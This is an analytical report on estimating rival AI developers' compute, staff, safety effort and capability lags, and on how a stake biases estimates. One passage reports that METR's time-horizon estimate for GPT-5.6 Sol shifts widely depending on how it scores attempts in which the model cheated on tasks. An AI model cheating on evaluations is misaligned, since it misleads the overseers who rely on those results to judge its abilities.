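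The images also can't show who uses the chips. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users. Anthropic is also the main named user of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which at 1,037 MW is the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). If Anthropic uses all of New Carlisle, the two sites give it between 1.0 and 2.0 GW, depending on its share of Colossus 2. OpenAI had estimated that Anthropic would have 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026. Testing that estimate would require Anthropic's rental contracts or a much more complete list of its other sites.

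## How many people work on AI at a rival developer?

DeepSeek had about 150 employees in January 2025, according to Patel and colleagues. A month earlier, the company's V3 paper listed 197 authors. A company normally has more employees than authors on a single paper, so the two figures probably count people differently. Patel and colleagues did not define their figure or give a source for it.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), a study for the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University think tank, sorts the V3 authors by job. It lists 148 in research and engineering, 30 who labelled data, 17 in business and compliance, and two who combined research with another role. Including those two, 150 people worked in research and engineering, the same as the staff figure. This may be a coincidence, but the simplest way to reconcile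 the numbers is that the 150 "employees" were technical staff. Some authors may also have been interns or worked for High-Flyer, the parent fund, which shares staff with DeepSeek.

### Who counts as staff?

Suppose a technology group reports 2,000 employees in its annual report. Of these, 300 build AI models full time, and another 100 spend half their time on models and half on the group's cloud business. An outside firm also supplies 600 data labellers. The AI staff is 300 if we count only the full-time model builders, 350 if we count the part-time ones as half each, 400 if we count every employee who works on models, and 1,000 if we add the labellers.

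A change in who is credited as an author can look like rapid hiring. DeepSeek's first paper, in January 2024, had 86 authors. It also named 53 people in business, compliance, data labelling and design without crediting them as authors. The V2 paper, in May, had 156 authors, including people in most of those roles. Comparing the author lists suggests growth of 81% in four months. Adding the 53 to the first list brings it to 139 and cuts the growth to 12%. Zegart and Johnston found that 40 of the 53 became authors on later papers, so an analyst who tracked only authors would have counted 40 existing staff as new hires.

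Cumulative author lists also include people who have left. Zegart and Johnston counted 223 authors on DeepSeek's first five papers. An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) counted 356 on seven papers, despite a stricter rule for inclusion. A cumulative count hardly ever falls, even if half the staff resign, so the 60% increase does not measure how much DeepSeek grew. Of the 223 people in the earlier count, only 31 had signed all five papers, and 22 had signed just one.

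### What each source misses

| Source | What it shows | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| Company statements | A total that the company chose to publish | Often no definition or date; may omit contractors and shared staff |
| Stock-market filings | Employees on a stated date | Usually omit contractors; private companies rarely file them |
| Professional profiles | Job titles and moves between employers | Miss people without a profile; include leavers who have not updated theirs |
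| Job advertisements | The skills and posts a company is looking for | Miss existing staff and informal hiring; one advertisement may cover many posts or none |
| Paper author lists | Contributors to published work | Miss staff on secret projects; may include interns, partners and leavers |

A company's regulatory filing gives the best count of its total staff. *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's registration statement, the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. But the total includes sales and operations staff, so comparing it with DeepSeek's 150 researchers and engineers would exaggerate the difference in research staff. The total also goes out of date quickly, because Anthropic's headcount doubled about every eight months on average over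 that period.

Outsiders have less evidence about staffing at Chinese developers. Few people in China use Western profile sites, so counts based on those sites tend to miss staff who have never studied or worked abroad. Job advertisements are a poor substitute at DeepSeek because it recruits at university events and does not always define a role before hiring someone. The main public evidence about its staff is therefore the author lists on its papers, and DeepSeek decides who appears on them.

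### China's share under different definitions

Talent trackers compare countries rather than companies. Some define a top researcher as someone with a paper at a leading AI conference, and assign nationality by the country of the person's first degree. Suppose 100 researchers meet the conference test, and 45 of them took their first degree in China. Only 20 of those 45 still work there, along with five who studied elsewhere, so China's share is 45% by first degree and 25% by workplace. The first figure is more useful for assessing Chinese universities, and the second for estimating the supply of researchers to Chinese employers. The conference test also misses people who work on unpublished models, so a developer that stopped publishing would seem to lose its best researchers.

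The same thing happens with real data on DeepSeek. Zegart and Johnston looked up its authors in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research papers, and found past or present affiliations for 201 of them:

| Rule | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation, past or present | 197 (98%) | 49 (24%) |
| Current affiliation | 171 (85%) | 15 (7%) |
| Only Chinese affiliations throughout | 111 (55%) | – |

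Zegart and Johnston use the last row to argue that China can now train leading AI researchers without sending them abroad. The figure may be too low, because the catalogue seems to mix some authors' records with those of other people who have the same name. The listed affiliations include Boston Children's Hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a fuel-cell manufacturer. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is listed as a researcher who moved back and forth between China and the United States, which is hard to reconcile with running a hedge fund in China. Zegart and Johnston do not explain how they distinguished people with the same name.

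Mistakenly matching a DeepSeek author with a namesake in Ohio removes the author from the group with purely Chinese careers and adds the namesake's papers and citations to the author's record. Such errors could partly explain why authors with American affiliations appear to be the most accomplished, averaging about 2,200 citations, compared with 1,059 for the whole group. They also weaken the comparison with OpenAI, whose authors on one paper had a median h-index (a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has) of 6, against 7 for DeepSeek's. Mistaken matches probably inflate DeepSeek's figure more than OpenAI's, because romanised Chinese names are especially easy to confuse.

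The 2026 update puts the share with purely Chinese careers at 53.5%, or 145 of the 271 authors with known affiliations. If all of the other 85 authors had worked only in China, the share would be 65%, and if none had, it would be 41%. The small fall from 55% is therefore no evidence that DeepSeek has changed where it recruits. Even the data on its core team are unstable. Both studies describe 31 people who had signed every paper. If both used the same rule, these are the same 31 people, since anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five. But the number with purely Chinese careers fell from 14, among the 28 with data, to ten. Corrections or new errors in the catalogue are a more likely cause than four people taking foreign posts while still writing papers for DeepSeek.

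### Estimating the people on no list

Analysts sometimes use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many people both lists miss. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture because they use it to estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then checking how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose one list of a company's researchers has 200 names, another has 150, and 60 names are on both. The first list caught 60 of the 150 people on the second, or 40%. If it also caught 40% of everyone else, the company has 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500 researchers. In general:

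Estimated total = (names on list A × names on list B) ÷ names on both

The two lists contain 290 different people, so the estimate of 500 implies that 210 are on neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone puts the 90% interval for the total at roughly 430 to 565.

The most important assumption is that being on one list does not make someone more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose the company also has 300 engineers who never publish and have no public profile. They cannot appear on either list, so the numbers stay at 200, 150 and 60, and the formula still gives 500 when the true total is 800. Researchers who often publish are also more likely to have a public profile, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

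The estimate can just as easily be too high. If one list mainly covers an American office and the other a Chinese one, they might share only 20 names, and the estimate would rise to 1,500. Missing 20 of the 60 shared names, perhaps because they are spelled differently, would give 750. Departures can also inflate the estimate. If a quarter of 500 researchers leave between the two lists and nobody replaces them, the formula can still give 500, although only 375 remain.

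The two author lists for DeepSeek's R1 paper are an example of dependent lists. Zegart and Johnston found 194 different names in the paper itself and, after removing duplicates, 195 in its online listing. Four names appear only in the paper and five only in the listing, so the two share 190. The formula gives an estimate of 199, exactly the number of names on the two lists together, which would mean that nobody was missing. The lists overlap so much because both cover the same paper, so the estimate cannot account for staff who did not work on it. Adding a list from a profile site would help only if it covered the same kinds of people, which is unlikely for a Chinese company.

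### Who works on safety?

Counts of safety staff are the hardest to compare, because most AI research has some bearing on safety and people use the counts to judge which developers are responsible. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff. Forty study how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, 60 test for dangerous abilities, 100 prevent misuse and 150 train models to follow instructions. The safety share is 4% if only the first group counts, 10% with the testers, 20% with the misuse teams as well and 35% with all four groups. One could reasonably include the last group because a model that ignores instructions can be dangerous, or exclude it because customers would pay for that work even if nobody cared about safety.

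A developer could therefore appear nearly nine times as committed to safety as an identical rival. Outsiders cannot easily correct for this by counting the people named on safety papers, because that would favour whichever company publishes more. A company that moved its safety researchers into product teams might also seem to have cut its safety staff, although they could be doing the same work.

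Anthropic has instead published the share of its research compute that goes to safety. *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, in The Indian Express, reports that in a sample week in July 2026, safety took about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and 12% of the compute used for research carried out by AI itself. When work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, so the 6% figure is conservative. If such work took another 10% of the compute, counting it as safety work would have given 16%.

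Compute is also a poor guide to the number of people. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic cautioned that safety research can take a lot of time without needing as much compute as training a leading model. If each safety researcher used a third as much compute as other researchers, 6% of the compute would correspond to about 16% of the researchers. The 6% is therefore not evidence that Anthropic has few safety staff, and it shouldn't be compared with another developer's headcount share. For a fair comparison, both companies would have to report the same categories of work, with dual-purpose work listed separately.

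### Do AI agents count as researchers?

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. That is nearly six agents for each of its 5,300 employees. But agents can run day and night, while employees are at work only 24% of the time if they work 40 hours a week. On average, about 1,300 employees are then working at any given moment, which makes about 24 agents for each working employee, four times the ratio for all employees.

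Neither ratio measures how much research the agents do, because an agent is not a fixed unit of labour. A developer can give a job to one agent or split it among 50. Agents running the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may have less varied ideas than a small team of people. Agents also need supervision. On a scale designed by Epoch AI, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, meaning that it completes most of a task while a person supervises. In most of the rest, it does large pieces of work under close human direction. It is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

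Human review can limit how much agents speed up a project. The Decoder reports that human review of code is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. If a ten-day project consists of six days of coding and four of planning and review, agents that write the code 20 times faster would cut it to 4.3 days. Even with instant coding, the project would take four days, so the speed-up could be at most 2.5 times.

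The best evidence on the overall effect comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted much of the report, which makes METR's conclusions harder to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much.

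Doubling a developer's staff would normally speed up research by less than a factor of two, because research also depends on compute and on experiments that take time. So if agents double the pace, they probably add the equivalent of more than 5,300 people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that everyone would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. By its reading, another group's model implies about eight times as fast, and an earlier statement by Anthropic implies about 40. Estimates of the amount of labour implied by METR's result could therefore differ eightfold.

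Measuring agents in money has similar problems. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports from Anthropic's filing that the value of its internal use of Claude, at the prices customers pay, first exceeded monthly personnel costs in April 2026. Those costs exclude payment in shares, a large part of staff pay at Anthropic. Including it would have delayed the crossover, though probably not for long, because the value of internal use rose more than 250-fold between January and September, or about twofold each month. The price of running an agent is also a poor guide to the quality of its work. By the third quarter of 2026, the amount of code added per engineer was more than 45 times its 2024 level, but METR found a far smaller increase in the pace of development.

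An estimate of a rival's research capacity should include agents, since leaving them out would miss much of the work now done at Anthropic. But they should have their own line, which states the type of work they do and how much humans supervise it. Agents also run on chips that a compute estimate may already include, so an analyst who credits a rival with 100,000 chips and then adds the 30,000 agents running on them to its staff counts part of the same resource twice.

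## How far behind is a rival's best model?

DeepSeek's own test results suggested that its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about two months behind the leading US models. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran different tests and put V4 Pro about eight months behind. Both figures are capability lags, meaning the time between one developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. The lag also depends on what the estimator counts as a match.

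### Turning a score into months

To calculate the lag, an estimator chooses a level of performance, usually the score of the rival's best model, and finds how long after the leader the rival first reached it.

Many estimators use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6. The first US model to score at least that high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 therefore lagged by 153 days, or 5.0 months.

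The estimator can also take the difference in scores on a single date and divide it by the rate of progress. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, with an ECI of 159.35. The best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024, so this method gives:

(159.35 − 151.60) ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.2 months

A day before GPT-5.5 Pro came out, the same calculation would have given 4.9 months. A new US model immediately increases a lag based on the score gap, but it can't change the date when US developers first reached 151.6.

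The rule for what counts as a match matters even more. Kimi K2.6 scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro, and the last leading US model it outscored was GPT-5, which was more than eight months old. Epoch AI uses a more lenient rule when it compares open and closed models. It resamples the benchmark results many times, recalculates the index each time, and counts the open model as caught up if it wins at least 5% of these comparisons. If Kimi K2.6 met that standard against GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 154.2, it would count as matching the best US models available until 5 February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger ones.

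| How to measure Kimi K2.6's lag | Months |
|---|---|
| From the end of GPT-5.2 Pro's lead, if the two plausibly tie | 2.4 |
| From the first US model to reach its score | 5.0 |
| Score gap divided by yearly progress | 6.2 |
| From the release of the last leading US model it outscored | 8.4 |

Epoch AI's average for open models shows the same effect. Between January and May 2026, open models were four months behind under the lenient rule, which counts a plausible tie as a match, and six months behind if they had to score strictly higher than the older model. The average gap was 8 points, or 6.4 months of progress at 15 points a year, which is close to the result under the stricter rule.

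Percentages are much harder to interpret. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, the original GPT-4 scores only 21% lower than GPT-5.5 Pro, although OpenAI released them three years apart.

### Announcement, release and completion

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026, scores slightly higher than o3. It came out 9.4 months after o3's release and 13.2 months after its announcement, so measuring from the announcement instead of the release adds almost four months to the lag.

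Neither date shows when OpenAI finished the model. Suppose an American developer finishes a model, tests it for three months and then releases it. Six months after that release, a Chinese rival releases an equally good model that it finished a month earlier. The lag is six months by release date but eight by completion date. Completion dates are better for judging who leads in research, but outsiders seldom know them. Release dates are more useful to customers and to anyone who has to defend against misuse.

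### Chinese models and open models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service or a partner's. Comparing open models with closed ones is different from comparing Chinese models with US ones, because some US models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, are open and some Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. People often use the two comparisons interchangeably because most leading Chinese models are open and the leading US models are closed.

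Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. Its estimate for Chinese models since 2023 was seven months, with a range from 4 to 14. The gap for open models was smaller partly because they include American models, such as Meta's Llama series. Epoch AI also counts a Chinese model as equal to a US one only if their scores are within one point, which differs from the rule it used for its 2026 figure for open models. The seven-month average is a poor guide to 2026 because Epoch AI estimated it before any Chinese model had passed o3.

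### Current estimates

The shortest recent estimates of the lag come from general tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time scored 60. A rival can therefore be only a few months behind and still be much less capable if the leader has just made a big advance.

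*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compares the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro with that of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. UK AISI also had the models attempt long attacks in simulated computer networks without help. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

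UK AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, but V4 Pro's lag must have been more than seven months on the main simulated network, which takes 32 steps to attack. It did worse there than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI gives the simulated networks less weight because it has only a few.

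UK AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag on its tests had narrowed. It may not keep narrowing. GLM-5.2 matched models from February 2026, but in April two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had seen. If no open model matches GPT-5.5 until the end of January 2027, the lag at that level will be about nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* already gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, in October 2026.

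News reports have overgeneralized UK AISI's result on hacking. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented it as a finding about Chinese AI in general, although UK AISI had warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

CAISI tests models in five subjects: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ is:

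p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales ability so that every 200 extra points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 has an even chance of solving, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

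| Estimator | Models compared | Test | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models | General index | 3.4 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, January–May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 with a strict match |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and closed models | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cyber | 6–7 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and US models | Five subjects | About 8 |

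The estimators also disagree about the trend. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows US models pulling away, whereas Artificial Analysis' index shows a roughly constant gap. It suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, but it also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable US model on five of seven benchmarks, which an agency that only wanted to make DeepSeek look bad would be unlikely to do. The choice of index alone can change the trend. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post, found that open models' lag followed a noticeably different curve on the ECI than on Artificial Analysis' index.

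By late November 2026, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could reach nine months. That was a warning about the future, so it does not contradict the shorter lags measured earlier in the year.

Officials tend to give a range without saying how they estimated it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind. Epoch AI's later scores fit the upper end of his range. DeepSeek's updated R1 model, from 28 May 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's o1, released 5.3 months earlier. In June 2026 Andrew Strait of UK AISI said open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). Sacks was describing China and Strait was describing open models, so the two statements do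 not show that China fell further behind over the year.

### When the scoring rule matters more than the model

The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, on its ARC-AGI-3 test, which measures how well a model learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other models because the standard software is the same for every developer, while the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the right tools. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with a rival's score on the standard software would treat a 37-point gain from the software as a difference between the models.

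The way evaluators score cheating can make an even larger difference. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks it completes half the time. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. Counting those attempts as failures rather than successes lowers the estimate. If the best models' time horizon doubles every four months, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals more than 18 months of progress, over twice CAISI's estimate of the gap between the United States and China.

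CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI thinks the likely reasons are its instructions to the model, the software around it, and the limit on how much text it can process. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with another tester's score for a rival model could therefore suggest a gap that doesn't exist.

Giving every model the same number of tokens may still favour one side. UK AISI allowed each model 100 million tokens on its simulated networks, which cost about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An equal budget in dollars would have given V4 Pro about 71 times as many tokens. It might still have stalled at the same step, but a test with equal budgets would be useful to someone worried about cheap attacks.

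### Comparison tables from developers

Developers usually publish a new model's scores beside those of rival models. They choose the benchmarks, and often how much reasoning time each model gets and which tools it can use. They may test the rival models themselves or copy the scores from their developers' announcements.

In July 2026, Moonshot published results from 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Counting wins treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 20, and a developer can add wins by including several similar tests. K3 also went straight to the top of Arena's coding leaderboard, but it was far behind the leading US models when UK AISI and CAISI tested a different skill, turning software flaws into working attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi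 K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*).

CAISI tested Anthropic's Opus 4.6, one of the rivals in DeepSeek's comparison, which makes the dispute over V4 Pro easier to examine. Opus 4.6 looked roughly equal to V4 Pro in DeepSeek's results but scored 199 points higher in CAISI's tests, which means its odds of solving a given task were about three times as high.

This does not mean that DeepSeek misreported its scores. CAISI reproduced its result on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. V4 Pro even beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, including all three mathematics contests, and trailed by only one and five points on two others. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the remaining three:

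| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 63% | 46% |

DeepSeek's report includes none of these three tests, so the choice of benchmarks explains much of the disagreement. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results, so it is unlikely to have picked tests because V4 Pro failed them. The hacking score is less certain than the other two because CAISI estimated it from a partial run.

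Developers also tend to report higher scores than independent testers find on the same benchmark. SPAR (2026), a student research site, compared 194 pairs of scores and found an average difference of 5.0 percentage points. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. If a developer copies a rival's published score into its table, both scores may be inflated by similar amounts. If it runs the rival's model itself with less effort or worse tools, only its own score is inflated.

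### Should estimators discount a rival's scores?

Some analysts think Chinese models' scores exaggerate their real ability. One reason is contamination, meaning that the training data include the test questions. A developer can also train a model specifically to do well on public tests without using the exact questions. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI agrees that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

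This is a good argument for trusting private tests more, but it doesn't justify lowering every Chinese score. According to the same analysis, private tests may be unfair to open models. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the original developers do. Estimators should also avoid making the same correction twice. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, which matches CAISI's figure, but CAISI's figure doesn't need doubling because its tests already include private questions.

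Critics also object that Chinese developers copy American abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claimed that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted this way. The progress does need explaining, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Distillation is one possible explanation, but Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest reason for that model's strong results is that Z.ai is very good at building models.

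Whether to discount copied abilities depends on what the estimate is for. Someone forecasting what Chinese developers could achieve without access to US models should discount them, because copying requires that access. A model trained on a rival's answers might also match the rival only on the tasks those answers cover, which testers can check with unfamiliar tasks. But someone preparing for cyberattacks should count the abilities in full, because a model that can break into a network is equally dangerous however it learned to.

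Unreleased models can instead make a lead look too small. Epoch AI notes that leading closed developers do not always release their most capable models. Its data include an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind that has no ECI score. The actual US lead may therefore be longer than the four-month gap between public models.

Chinese developers, like American ones, may have better models than the ones they release. If both hold their models back for two months, the lag between their best models is the same as the lag between their released models. An estimator who adds months for unreleased American models needs evidence that American developers wait longer than Chinese ones, and should publish the result separately from the lag between released models. The released-model lag is the right figure for customers, because they can't use unreleased models.

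## Does a stake in the answer change the estimate?

People who have to argue one side of a dispute tend to make estimates that favour it, even when both sides have read the same evidence and can earn money by being accurate. Researchers have measured this effect in experiments since the early 1990s. The effect is harder to measure in institutions, because an agency or company with a stake in a figure usually has different information from everyone else.

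### Experiments with assigned sides

In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and colleagues gave 80 undergraduates and 80 law students the same 27 pages of material from a Texas road accident case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. They randomly assigned each student to one side and asked them to predict how much a judge had awarded. McAdams (1998), a law professor who reviewed these experiments, reports that the students playing the motorcyclist predicted $14,527 more on average than those playing the driver. When the researchers asked what settlement would be fair, the gap was $17,709. The judge had awarded $30,560.

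The students then negotiated a settlement, with every $10,000 in the case worth $1 to them. Bluffing does not explain the gap in their predictions, because they knew the other side would never see the predictions and they earned a $1 bonus for predicting within $5,000 of the award.

The experiment cannot show which side was more wrong, because the "judge" was really an expert whom the researchers had asked to value the case (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019, *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*). Random assignment does show that the role caused the gap, since the two groups otherwise differed only by chance.

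In the experiment reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), some students learned their role before reading the file and others only afterwards. The two sides' predictions differed only when the students had learned their roles first. Those pairs settled 72% of the time, compared with 94% of the others. Autor explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006) that the reasoning behind the design is that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. An analyst who knows which answer an employer wants before opening the file is in the same position as the students who learned their roles first.

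Those figures probably overstate the effect on settlements. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first, but by a much smaller margin. Their statistical analysis gave more support to no effect than to an effect, although they still describe the replication as successful.

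More information does not necessarily reduce bias, because it also gives each side more material to choose from. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that background information about a dispute made people's views of a fair outcome more self-serving.

Listing the weaknesses of their own side reduced students' bias in one experiment. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the same case with 98 business students and asked half of them to make such a list. The gap between the two sides' predictions was $21,783 without the exercise and $4,676 with it. The sample was small, and the standard errors imply a 95% interval for the reduction of roughly $3,000 to $31,000. Stark and Milyavsky's copy of the instructions shows that the researchers also told the students who listed weaknesses that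 plaintiffs' answers were typically $20,000 higher than defendants'. Some students may simply have adjusted their answers to allow for that difference.

Stark and Milyavsky removed a sentence they thought was too suggestive and tested 468 law students. Listing weaknesses still reduced the bias in predictions of the award, but not in views of a fair settlement. In earlier work by Babcock and colleagues, merely telling people about the bias had no effect. People expected their opponents to be biased but thought they were immune themselves.

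Experience does not reliably keep a stake in the answer from biasing an estimate. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles in which they had extensive experience were too optimistic. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, reports that psychologists assessing how dangerous a defendant is give higher risk scores if they believe the prosecution has hired them. Stark and Milyavsky also cite a study of practising lawyers in which thinking about the opposing case did not reduce overconfidence about real cases.

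In the accident experiments, the motorcyclists' predictions were on average almost twice the drivers'. Published estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differed about fivefold, so a bias of this size would explain only part of that gap. But the students had only a few dollars at stake, and nobody knows how the effect grows when the stakes are billions.

### Share analysts and their banks' clients

Share analysts provide some of the best evidence from outside laboratory experiments, because they publish thousands of ratings that can be compared with how the shares later performed. Many work for banks that also earn fees as underwriters, helping companies sell new shares. An underwriter has a reason to want its analysts to praise the company whose shares it is selling.

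Lin and McNichols, in *Underwriting Relationships, Analysts' Earnings Forecasts and Investment Recommendations* (1998), compared underwriters' analysts with analysts at other firms who covered the same companies. The underwriters' analysts gave more favourable recommendations and predicted faster long-term growth, but their earnings forecasts were not generally higher. The stake seems to have had more influence on the forecasts that were harder to check. A company soon publishes its earnings, so an inflated forecast would embarrass the analyst within months, whereas few people check a long-term growth forecast years later.

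Companies might also choose banks whose analysts already admire them. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), therefore looked at how shares performed after they were recommended. Those recommended by underwriters' analysts did worse than those recommended by others, so better information doesn't explain the underwriters' higher opinions. The analysts may still have been sincere, since a company could have picked a bank whose analysts honestly overrated it, but investors who followed their advice would have done worse either way.

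A later study by Barber, Lehavy and Trueman compared investment banks with independent research firms between 1996 and 2003. The independent firms' "buy" recommendations earned almost 8 percentage points more a year than the banks'. The banks did better on "hold" and "sell" recommendations. A bank has a reason to praise a company whatever its analysts think, but seldom has a reason to criticise it, so its criticism is better evidence than its praise.

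### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many American officials believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

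American intelligence agencies could not agree on a forecast. Their joint estimate of August 1960, NIE 11-8-60, gave three possible Soviet programmes, each with different supporters:

| Estimator | Soviet ICBMs on launchers, mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |

The order fits the services' budget interests. The CIA bought no missiles, but the Air Force operated the American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet force was an argument for buying more of both. The Army wanted money for ground troops and the Navy was building submarines armed with Polaris missiles, so both stood to lose if the Air Force's programmes got a larger share of the budget.

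Satellite photographs soon showed that all the forecasts were too high. The Corona spy satellites first returned film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The Soviet Union actually had only four launchers at Plesetsk, its one operational base, apart from those at its test range.

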